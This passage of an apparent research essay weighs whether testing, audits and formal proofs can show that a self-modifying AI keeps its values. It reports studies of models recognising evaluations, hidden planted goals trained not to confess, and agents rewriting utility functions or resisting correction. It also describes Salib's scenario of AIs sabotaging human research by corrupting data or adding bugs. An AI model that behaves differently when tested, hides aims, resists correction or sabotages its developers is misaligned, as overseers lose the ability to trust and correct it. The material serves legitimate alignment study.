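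The system may also have changed since the tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards. An AI that rewrote itself every week would never run for long in any one form. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a system which changes its own method of improvement may invalidate earlier checks. It also cites evidence that the scores a system uses to accept its own updates can rise while its answers become less correct by an outside standard.

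### When the judge is weaker than the system

Tests also depend on somebody noticing the failures. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) observes that passengers in a self-driving car understand the streets well enough to take over the driving. He then imagines a company whose AI talks to everybody through electronic companions and learns in detail how billions of people influence one another. The company's chief executive can't follow any of this, so he gives up and tells the AI to maximise profits. The chief executive would presumably also be a poor judge of whether the AI's plans were decent.

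If a judge catches only one failure in ten, 10,000 trials with no detected failures bound the true failure rate at 0.3% instead of 0.03%. If the judge never catches some kind of failure, no number of trials can bound how often it happens.

Judging work can be much easier than doing it. Most people can check the answers to a crossword they couldn't have solved. This helps when a good answer is easy to recognise, but a bad plan for reorganising a country's economy may look fine to everybody for twenty years. As AIs become more capable, more of their work will probably be this hard to judge.

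Having a panel of AIs help with the judging is probably better than relying on a single judge, but multiplying their error rates together would understate how often they are wrong at the same time, because their errors are not independent. Software engineers have tried something similar, with separate teams writing several versions of a program and the versions voting on each answer. If each of three versions failed on one input in a million, and they failed independently, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict, as Butler and Finelli report. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so even versions with nothing else in common tend to fail on the same ones. AIs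 that have learned from the same books are even less independent than such versions.

### Models that recognise tests

The argument so far does not depend on the system recognizing that it is being tested, but models often do recognize this. In one test, Claude 3 Opus wrote that part of the material might have been inserted "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model several questions about them, such as whether the user had a real need or somebody was assessing the answers. The score was roughly the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between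 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. They also depend on the models answering honestly. The models may have been responding partly to style, since every judge found transcripts from Anthropic's Claude models more like real use than those from other companies' models.

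Models also say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% during training. The model may have become better at recognising tests, or only more likely to mention its suspicions.

A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models whose weights are public. They compared each model's activity after phrases like "You are talking to a real user" with its activity after "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the difference as a measure. In all six models, this measure separated benchmark questions from real users' messages, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale at the best layer of the network. Benchmark questions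 and users' messages also differ in style, which may explain some of this separation. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model suspected a test. The models also weren't noticeably more likely to mention a test on questions where the internal signal was stronger.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. If it doesn't, the trials it recognises provide no evidence about real use. Suppose a model mistakes only 500 of 10,000 trials for real use and behaves well in all 10,000. The bound on its failure rate in real use is then 3/500, or 0.6%, rather than 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The testers wouldn't know this, because they couldn't tell which 500 trials to count.

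Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was aligned. The model's outputs so often included suspicions that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

One response is to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which interfering with such signals changed behaviour relevant to safety, which makes ordinary tests less reliable. If a model behaves just as well with the signal suppressed, that is some evidence that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising a test, though researchers may not have found every way in which the model represents being tested.

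### Searching for a hidden aim

Auditors can also search for a hidden aim instead of waiting for it to affect a test. Researchers check whether this works by planting an aim in a model and seeing if auditors who don't know what it is can find it. In one such exercise in 2025, three of four human teams found the planted aim.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which reports that result, also describes the same kind of test on a larger scale, with an AI as the auditor. The researchers trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy, while others tried to make users emotionally attached to them. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. They told the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, that there was a behaviour to find but not what it was. It questioned each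 model and then made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the model's output was more likely to reveal what it had learned.

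Even 58% is generous, because the auditor had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. An auditor of a real system wouldn't know whether there was, and one that always returns ten suspicions can never clear a system. But a more capable auditor might have done better.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a hidden aim. An auditor who would find such an aim 58% of the time, and never raises false alarms, finds nothing. The chance of a hidden aim then falls to about 30% (0.42/1.42). For the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22%, and a clean audit at that rate would reduce the chance only to about 44%. So an audit is worth doing, but a clean result leaves much of the original doubt.

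Looking inside a model may help an auditor only a little, or even make the audit less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor several tools for looking inside models. Where the researchers had taught the behaviour through written descriptions and used the weaker of two methods to discourage confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. When one tool pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, the model often confessed to faults it didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads.

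Examining a model's internals helped most when it suggested what to ask about. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Among the models that were easier to audit, the auditor discovered this through ordinary conversation in one of 16 attempts. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features found some related to AI governance and criticism of government, and with that hint the auditor succeeded in eight. But with each of two tools that examined only behaviour, the auditor succeeded in 15 of the 16.

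These results suggest that looking inside a model isn't yet a better way to find hidden aims than watching what it does. But it provides a different kind of evidence, which is valuable because a model that behaves perfectly in a test may still show internally that it has recognised the test. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real drift, because the narrow training used to plant them tends to leave identifiable traces, while gradual changes in values over many rounds of training might not.

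### What a theory of values would need

The best reply is that engineers don't usually gain confidence by counting trials. For a bridge, they calculate the load it will bear, make it stronger than it needs to be and test some of the parts. Physics lets them extrapolate from those few tests to loads that nobody has tried. If something similar were true of values, a few well-chosen tests might be enough.

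Littlewood and Strigini explain why tests can show more about a bridge than about software. Bridge-builders have a well-tested theory. Their materials behave continuously, so a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. They also know what puts a bridge under stress, so they can test it with more than it will meet in use. Software normally has neither this continuity nor known sources of stress. A program may handle the inputs 9 and 11 correctly and crash on 10. Butler and Finelli make the related point that physical faults in hardware obey the laws of physics, but programming errors come from faulty human reasoning, which has no comparable laws.

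Fermi also had a theory. His team measured the neutrons as they added layers to the pile, and used the measurements to estimate how many layers it would need to sustain a reaction. They could extrapolate from a pile that was too small to one that was big enough because the same physics applied to both.

A comparable theory of values would need a measurable quantity, presumably inside the system, that reliably indicated what the system would aim at in new situations. The theory would also have to explain how that quantity changes as the system becomes more capable or modifies itself. If small modifications always produced small changes in values, developers could watch for drift and stop in time. But if values changed suddenly at certain thresholds, the theory would have to predict where those thresholds were.

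The theory would also need to explain what puts a system's values under stress. Plausible sources are the chance to gain power, freedom from oversight, and persuasive arguments for abandoning a commitment. A developer could then expose a system to more of each than it would ever meet in use, as an engineer overloads a beam. But nobody knows whether a system that resists a large temptation will also resist every smaller one, let alone whether one that resists a million arguments will resist the next. Most importantly, the theory would have to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Researchers would have to use it to predict how the next generation of models would behave in some new situation, before anybody had trained them, and be right repeatedly.

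Nothing like this exists yet. Some properties of models do change regularly with size. Li and colleagues cite one study which found that evaluation awareness grows predictably with size across four families of models with public weights, but unfortunately evaluation awareness makes tests less informative. A proof about a system's design would also avoid the need to count trials, but it would apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which the real system might not match.

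Without a theory, developers could try to build trust through small changes, running each version long enough to establish a record before making the next. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this where feasible, but they warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that wasn't built to bear it. The approach is also slow, and a developer with competitors may not be willing to wait.

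Another approach is to avoid relying on such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that has to be safer than that needs separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent for AI is for people to remain able to switch a system off and undo what it has done. This is sensible as long as they could still stop the system if its values turned out to be bad. Once AIs make most of the important decisions, the separate safety mechanism would probably have to consist of other AIs, and somebody would have to check their values too.

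## Proofs about idealised self-modifying agents

Some researchers have tried to prove that an AI of a certain design would keep its goals however often it changed itself, because a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, while a test covers only the cases somebody tries. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post introducing his 2013 paper with Marcello Herreshoff, Yudkowsky explains that a valid proof is as reliable as its axioms no matter how many times an agent depends on it. It therefore avoids the risk that builds up over a billion unproved changes. He didn't expect proofs to provide absolute safety, but he thought they might suit certain early changes, when the AI was modifying itself inside the predictable environment of a computer chip.

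### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. In his example, an agent that loves books would refuse to become one that burns them, because it judges the change by the goals it has beforehand, even though it would be happy with the result afterwards.

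The argument assumes that the agent foresees that the edit will change what it does, and that it judges the result by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what happens when either assumption fails.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent acts in the world at each step and also chooses the policy (its rule for selecting actions) or the utility function that it will have at the next step. It can choose almost any replacement, and the change itself carries no penalty. The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected total, with later steps counting for less. Everitt and colleagues judge the agent's performance by the utility function it started with, which they assume captures what its designers wanted.

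The proofs cover three agents that value the future differently. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function but correctly predicts that a modified self will act differently.

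Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. Suppose the AI has 100 games left, gets one point for each win and counts every game equally. It will win 60 games if it keeps its goal, but only five if it uses the bug, because the new utility function gives it no reason to play well.

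| Agent | Expected score if it keeps its goal | Expected score if it rewrites its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic | 60 | 5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects 100 points because its new utility function will award a point for every game, won or lost. The ignorant agent still counts only wins but assumes it will keep playing as well as before, so it is indifferent between the options and may change its goal by accident. The realistic agent expects to win only five games after the change, so it keeps its current goal.

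Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is always satisfied is an optimal policy in any environment. An ignorant agent can, by its own estimate, do equally well after any self-modification. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function. Self-modification is therefore harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of self-modification and evaluates them with its current utility function.

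Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that agents won't choose to change their utility functions under some common assumptions. According to Everitt and colleagues, his result showed only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Their own result covers all optimal policies, which is more useful for safety because a designer wants to rule out failures.

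The result for realistic agents is close to a tautology. An agent that maximises wins, and correctly predicts that a change will reduce its wins, won't make the change. The results for the other two agents are more informative because they show that a small difference in design can remove this protection. Everitt and colleagues warn that many AI systems are built around reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward signal, and that some ways of doing this would produce a hedonistic agent. In the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, and might be hard to stop.

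If the realistic agent's designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people want, it will have a reason to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. It could also tamper with the chess program so that the program reported wins it hadn't earned, because the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives. Under the theorem, the agent keeps whatever goal it starts with, including any mistakes in it. For its values to mature, its original goal would have to include accepting good corrections.

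### Agents that make small mistakes

No real system always finds the best action or knows its environment perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked how much a nearly perfect agent could lose by modifying itself. They considered four kinds of error: choosing actions slightly worse than the best ones, having a slightly wrong utility function, having slightly wrong beliefs about the world, and caring too little about the future.

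Their model makes several other assumptions. The agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and modification has no direct effect on the world or on utility. Nobody outside can correct the agent. It is separate from its environment, runs forever, and can gain between 0 and 1 in utility at each step. Each error has a fixed upper limit, and the results describe the worst case within that limit. The agent discounts the future exponentially, multiplying the value of each later step by another factor of γ, a number below 1.

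If the agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), whether or not it can modify itself. Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. From any point onwards, an agent can expect a value of at most 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so this agent loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. An error of 0.01 in its beliefs could cause a larger loss, up to about 1.65. Neither loss grows with time, because the agent picks the best successors it can using its almost correct knowledge, and they do the same.

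By contrast, an agent that chooses imperfectly can have an expected loss at step t as large as ε/γ^(t − 1), until it has lost everything there was to gain. This is because the agent discounts later losses, so a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t − 1) × δ at the first step. An agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε may therefore accept any later loss whose discounted value is no more than ε. With the same figures as before, the possible loss is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44 and the full 10 after 66.

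Better decisions only delay this. An agent ten times as accurate would gain another 22 steps. The agent is like a young man who cares so little about his old age that he signs a contract that will ruin him at seventy. The bound also applies only to the average over possible histories, so an agent could accept complete ruin in some unlikely event however small ε is.

The result is worrying, but it depends heavily on discounting. If γ were 1, the possible loss would be ε at every step and would not grow. The risk is greatest for agents whose makers care about the distant future but added a discount factor to make the calculations manageable, which Tětek and colleagues consider a likely reason for adding one. They don't claim that a typical agent would decline this quickly. They also left out human correction, and they see their results as a reason to study such correction further.

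### Why an agent can't simply trust its own proofs

An agent in these models can evaluate a successor by working out what it will do, unless the successor is much cleverer. Someone who could predict every move of a better chess player could play as well as that player. So an agent needs some general reason to trust a successor whose individual decisions it can't foresee. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this requirement the Vingean principle.

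Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, using a proof system T with fixed axioms and rules. The AI wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule, so it must first prove in T that the successor will be safe. The obvious argument is that the successor will act only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

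The AI can check the first premise by reading the successor's code, but to establish the second, it has to prove in T that T is trustworthy. Löb's theorem (1955) makes this impossible. It states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then T also proves φ.

Let φ be "pressing the red button is safe", and suppose that pressing it would kill everybody. If T could prove that it is trustworthy about φ, it would also prove φ. A general proof of trustworthiness would cover every statement, including false ones, so T would prove everything and be useless. The AI can establish that T is trustworthy about a particular action only if T can already prove that action safe, which makes the trust unnecessary.

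Trusting that any proof of φ would be correct can lead to a proof of φ, because a sentence can refer to its own provability. Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ is true". Now suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".

1. If T proved L, then T would also prove that it had proved L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can represent. Combined with L itself, that would give a proof of φ.
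2. So if T proves L, it proves φ, and by the supposition φ is then true. All of this reasoning can take place inside T, which means that T proves "if T proves L, then φ is true".
3. But that sentence is equivalent to L. So T proves L.
4. T therefore also proves that it has proved L, and with the result of step 2 it proves φ.

One way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system. If the parent uses T plus an extra axiom stating that whatever T proves is true, it can trust a child that uses T alone. But the child can't trust a grandchild that uses T. A parent that starts with ten layers of such axioms can have only ten generations of trusted successors, too few for a system that might rebuild itself a million times.

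Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that would approve very similar successors with the same goals, which would then do the same in turn. They called these tiling agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presents technical ways of avoiding the obstacle, first in simple settings and then in deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. They considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved and described their extension to probabilistic environments as very crude.

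Two larger problems remained. First, methods that work for proofs don't carry over directly to probabilities, because a proof stays valid whatever the agent learns later, while a probability can change with new evidence. Second, a real agent has limited time to think, so it can't look for the best possible successor. But if it accepts any successor that is good enough, it may accept one that is only just good enough. Under a third rule, from Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-improving machine, a program rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Yudkowsky thought this rule left too much unspecified.

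A commenter on the post doubted that the research was relevant, because there might be billions of equally plausible models of a self-improving AI and the chance that this one mattered was tiny. He compared the paper to a study of how to stop China's economy from changing in ways that would make its GDP fall. Yudkowsky replied that research on a hard question has to start somewhere, and that a formal attempt at least lets people say exactly what they can't yet do. He argued that someone who couldn't describe a perfect chess player even with unlimited computing power would be too confused about chess to build a limited one. This is a good defence of doing the research, but it doesn't make the theorems evidence about any existing AI.

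### Trust without certainty

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried to show this in *Understanding Trust* (2025). By their definition, an agent trusts another, such as its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them.

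Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Intuitively, it doesn't need to restrict its future choices, because it will keep to a good plan anyway.

The first of their three theorems concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, with an action for every situation it might meet. The theorem assumes only fairness, meaning that results depend on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how it produces that behaviour. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron, or it could pretend to and then behave exactly as if it had. Under fairness both options lead to the same results, so rewiring gains nothing and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent makes all its decisions in advance, so it never has to trust a later decision-maker.

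The second theorem is about an agent that decides what to do in each situation separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is wiped in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again, although pressing green twice would have earned more. This gives the agent a reason to turn itself into one that plans all its choices together. The theorem assumes that these problems don't arise, which Demski and colleagues admit is a bold assumption that they can't justify.

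The third theorem replaces that assumption with more detailed ones. Each modification may change only a single decision and can't force further modifications. The agent must value modifying itself exactly as much as acting the new way without the modification. It must know its own decision rule, but need not know which actions the rule will produce. It must be sure that its best action in any one situation is also part of the best combination of actions. And it must value an action it hasn't yet worked out at least as highly as it would if it already knew which action was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

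This theorem does meet the Vingean principle, because the agent trusts later decisions that it can't predict. Demski and colleagues nonetheless describe all three proofs as sketches and call the limits on self-modification severe. They expect to be able to relax those limits, but not completely. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good one, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

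A more basic weakness is that these agents have nothing to gain from becoming cleverer. They can already behave in any way that self-modification would allow, like the robot that only pretends to use the soldering iron. A real AI would modify itself because it couldn't otherwise think fast enough or well enough. Demski and colleagues agree that a realistic theorem would have to cover agents that are unsure how their own unfinished calculations will turn out, but they have only conjectures about such agents. The theorems are also about motives, so they don't rule out that an agent with no wish to change its values could change them by mistake.

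### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue that nobody could ever verify an AI's behaviour, because of a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can examine any program whatever and always report correctly whether its behaviour has a given property. (The exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none does.)

To see why, suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it would ever launch a missile. Given any program that has no access to missiles, we could write a new program that runs the first one to the end and then launches a missile. The new program launches a missile if and only if the first one finishes. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether any program will eventually finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

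A developer needs to check only one program, not every possible program, and she can choose how to write it. Suppose nobody understands most of a heating controller's code, but its last line lowers any target temperature above 25 degrees to 25. If nothing else in the code can change or bypass that line, it is easy to prove that the controller never sets a target above 25 degrees. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a much harder, machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires.

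A checker can also be allowed to return "unknown". A developer who rejects every program the checker can't verify will lose some good programs but never accept a bad one. A self-modifying AI could treat possible successors the same way. This would avoid the obstacle posed by Rice's theorem, though the AI might improve more slowly than less careful rivals. Löb's theorem could still cause trouble if the AI had to trust whatever its successor later proved.

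A proof also needs a precise statement of what to verify, which is harder to provide. "Never ask for more than 25 degrees" is precise, but "look after people" isn't. A proof that an AI met some written definition of looking after people wouldn't show that the definition was right.

### Keeping the ability to learn

An AI whose designers got its goals slightly wrong needs to remain open to correction. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies how self-modification can damage an agent's ability to learn. Its theorem is about learning in general, but it matters here if an AI gets or keeps its values through people's corrections.

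Suppose a bank's AI learns which payments to block from examples that staff have labelled. If it can only choose a cut-off amount, it can learn roughly where the cut-off belongs from a few examples. But if it can adopt any rule, including an endless list of exceptions, it can fit a thousand examples perfectly and still do anything with the next payment. The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the available rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a single cut-off and infinite for endless lists of exceptions.

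In learning theory, a learner given enough examples is guaranteed to get close to the best rule available to it, wherever the examples come from. Wang and colleagues show that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if every version it could turn itself into stays within a fixed limit on flexibility. Without a limit, an agent may keep making itself more flexible because each change improves its immediate score, until it can no longer learn a task it could once have learned. The proof that this will happen assumes that the agent also gets at least a small direct reward for greater flexibility.

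One proposal is for an agent to accept a change to itself only if the change passes two checks. It must improve the agent's results by a set margin on data held back from training, and it must keep the new version within a preset limit on flexibility. In a simulation, an agent that used both checks accepted a few early changes and then no more. Agents without the checks kept changing themselves and made more and more errors on new data.

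A system can still succeed without the guarantee. For example, large neural networks can often memorise their training data and still do well on new examples. The theorem also assumes that examples arrive independently from a source that never changes. Corrections to a powerful AI wouldn't meet this assumption, because people would correct only what they noticed, and the AI's actions would affect what they noticed.

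A revised version of the paper appeared in 2026 under the title *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Another 2026 paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, applies the idea to AI safety. It argues that human feedback, written principles and safety testing all work by sending the system signals to learn from or obey, so an agent that has made itself resistant to updates could be beyond correction even if it behaves well today. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that no fixed number of corrections is guaranteed to be enough. But it adds a different danger from the one Everitt and colleagues found, because an agent of the kind Wang and colleagues describe could lose the ability to learn without intending to, whereas Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent might stop learning on purpose to protect its goal.

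### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI that understood how hard it is to be sure a successor will share its goals might decide not to build one. A more capable system with different goals would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that it would threaten humans. This argument challenges the usual assumption that an AI would improve itself whenever it could, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

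An AI may not pass on its goals to its successor, even if it trains the successor the way it was trained itself. Salib imagines an AI trained to produce paperclips with a formula that rewarded it for each one. The AI made its paperclips by bending wire, and came to value bending metal rather than making paperclips. It then trains a successor with the same formula, but the successor discovers that casting is quicker and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement according to the formula but a disaster by the first AI's values, because it will use up metal that the first AI wanted to bend.

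Other methods have problems too. Exact copies would have the same goals, but they would be rivals if each wanted to bend as much metal as possible itself. Running an AI on faster hardware without retraining it is safer, but Salib suspects that a mind running thousands of times faster would face such different choices that its priorities might change anyway.

Salib then argues that an AI would most likely acquire three abilities in this order: recognising the danger of a successor with different goals, improving itself, and making a successor share its goals. To recognise the danger, an AI needs to know only that it has goals and that a more capable system might have others. To improve itself, it also needs to know a great deal about machine learning. Making a capable successor that shares its goals is harder still, because most ways of making a capable successor would give it different goals.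 Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will stall for a while at about human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

In some other orders, an AI would learn to align its successors early and then improve itself without pausing. Salib is less worried about these cases than one might expect, because if alignment were that easy, humans would probably have solved it too.

Joshua Gans reached a related conclusion in an earlier paper, using formal economic models. According to Salib, Gans had to assume that an AI could improve itself only by creating specialised systems for gaining power, and that the AI couldn't solve the alignment problem. Salib's argument doesn't need either assumption, but it has other weak points.

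An AI's fear of being replaced matters only if the AI can influence whether a company trains a more capable model. Salib accepts that humans might push ahead on their own, but suggests that the first few AIs able to improve themselves might cooperate to stop them, perhaps by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. Such sabotage would worry people who want AIs to accept human control.

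Not building a successor can also be dangerous for an AI. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it soon with a model whose goals it can't influence, and expects to get only 10% of what it wants after that. If it built a successor first, there would be a 40% chance that the successor shared its goals and achieved everything it wants, and a 60% chance that it got nothing. By its own goals, it should build the successor, because 40% in expectation is better than 10%. Salib mentions that developers stop running obsolete models, but he treats this only as a reason for AIs to hold back human research.

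Recognising that something is dangerous doesn't always stop someone from doing it. Many people understand the arguments about AI risk and build more capable AIs anyway, partly because they expect their competitors to do so. Salib thinks AIs could avoid this race more easily than people, since there might be few of them and they might be able to show each other their code. But he concedes in a footnote that understanding another AI's code could be hard in itself. If two AIs can't predict each other's actions, each has the same reason to race that companies have.

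Even if Salib is right, an AI that refuses to improve itself is protecting its own goals, which may not be human ones. The main benefit for people is more time to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds a system they can't control. Delaying the transition would be valuable, but it isn't evidence that values would survive it.

### Systems without a written goal

The agents in the theorems by Everitt and colleagues start with a definite utility function, and the proofs compare everything that happens later with that function. A trained network has no separate component that specifies a utility function, and it may have learned to pursue something other than the objective its developers trained it on.

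Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. It needed a key for each chest and got a reward only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Then the researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were now useless. Somebody who copied the training formula into a successor to preserve the AI's goal would have copied a goal that the AI didn't quite have.

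Another idea is to infer a utility function from the network's behaviour. This is always possible because, as Everitt and colleagues note, any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives the highest score to whatever the policy does. But such a function would encode the network's mistakes and habits as faithfully as its concern for people, and it would assign lower utility to every correction.

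The theorems also depend on how an agent evaluates a change before making it. When developers retrain a network, the network may not evaluate the change at all. An AI agent that edits its own notes or instructions does make something like a choice, but its design doesn't ensure that it always chooses the same way. Like the realistic agent, it might judge one edit by its present aims. Like the ignorant agent, it might accept another without noticing that the edit will change how it behaves. Finding out which it does requires letting it edit itself and observing the edits it accepts.

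## Experiments in which models change themselves or train others

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models edit their own system prompts, the text a model receives before every conversation, and recorded what they kept. The models' weights stayed fixed. Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round, it drafted a prompt, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted the draft or declared that it had finished. The adopted prompt became the starting point for the next round, and runs could last up to 20 rounds.

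Stroganov tested Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro with three different instructions. He asked each model to make a better version of itself in some runs and a happier version in others. In the rest, he gave it no goal and said it could do anything or nothing. He ran each model three times with each instruction, for a total of 54 runs.

### What the models kept in their prompts

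To measure values, Stroganov had a language model split the first and last prompt of each run into separate statements and name the value in each. He counted a value as shared if it appeared in at least five of the nine runs for every model. Honesty, clarity and curiosity met this threshold, but helpfulness fell one run short because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs.

The three values already appeared in the first prompts the models wrote, so the editing didn't produce them. For comparison, Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without letting them edit anything. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's answers. The most likely explanation is that the model's unchanged weights produced the same values in every round.

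The values also persisted less completely than this suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped all of an earlier prompt's words for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. Sometimes the model was only being brief. One Claude Sonnet run ended with "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together," which has no word for helpfulness but worked as well as a longer version in the model's own tests.

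When the models were free to choose their aims, they mostly described a helpful assistant and stopped. They declared themselves finished in 15 of the 18 free runs, compared with seven of the 18 runs in which they were trying to improve. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from the free runs for words about domination, deception and seeking power, and found none. This is mildly reassuring, but a keyword search would miss a bad aim described in pleasant language, and companies had trained all six models to be helpful assistants.

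The request to be happier had a larger effect. The short instruction said that the goal was the model's own happiness, not the user's. On average, only 31% of the prompts in the happiness runs mentioned the user, compared with 99% in the improvement runs. GPT-4o gradually stopped describing itself as an AI and ended up with something like a human wellness philosophy.

Stroganov also checked whether the changes in the improvement runs were improvements. He took questions a model had used in its own tests and generated two answers to each, one under the earlier prompt and one under the later. The same model, using the earlier prompt, then chose between the answers without labels showing which prompt had produced which. He counted a choice only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers.

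| Model | Comparisons | Later prompt better | Earlier prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

This resembles the test for endorsed change, because the earlier version judged the later one. But the earlier version judged which answer was better, mostly to ordinary questions, so a model could pass even if its values had shifted. Most of the wins for the two Claude models came from the first round, when the earlier prompt was empty.

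The most striking evidence of persistence comes from a GPT-4o run that Stroganov let continue for 101 rounds. The shared values were still in the prompt at the end. In a typical round, though, the model replaced words like "Enhanced" and "Innovative" with "Unbounded" and "Pioneering" and described the result as a remarkable evolution. The edits made no detectable difference to its answers, which weakens the run as evidence that values persist.

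### An index of drift

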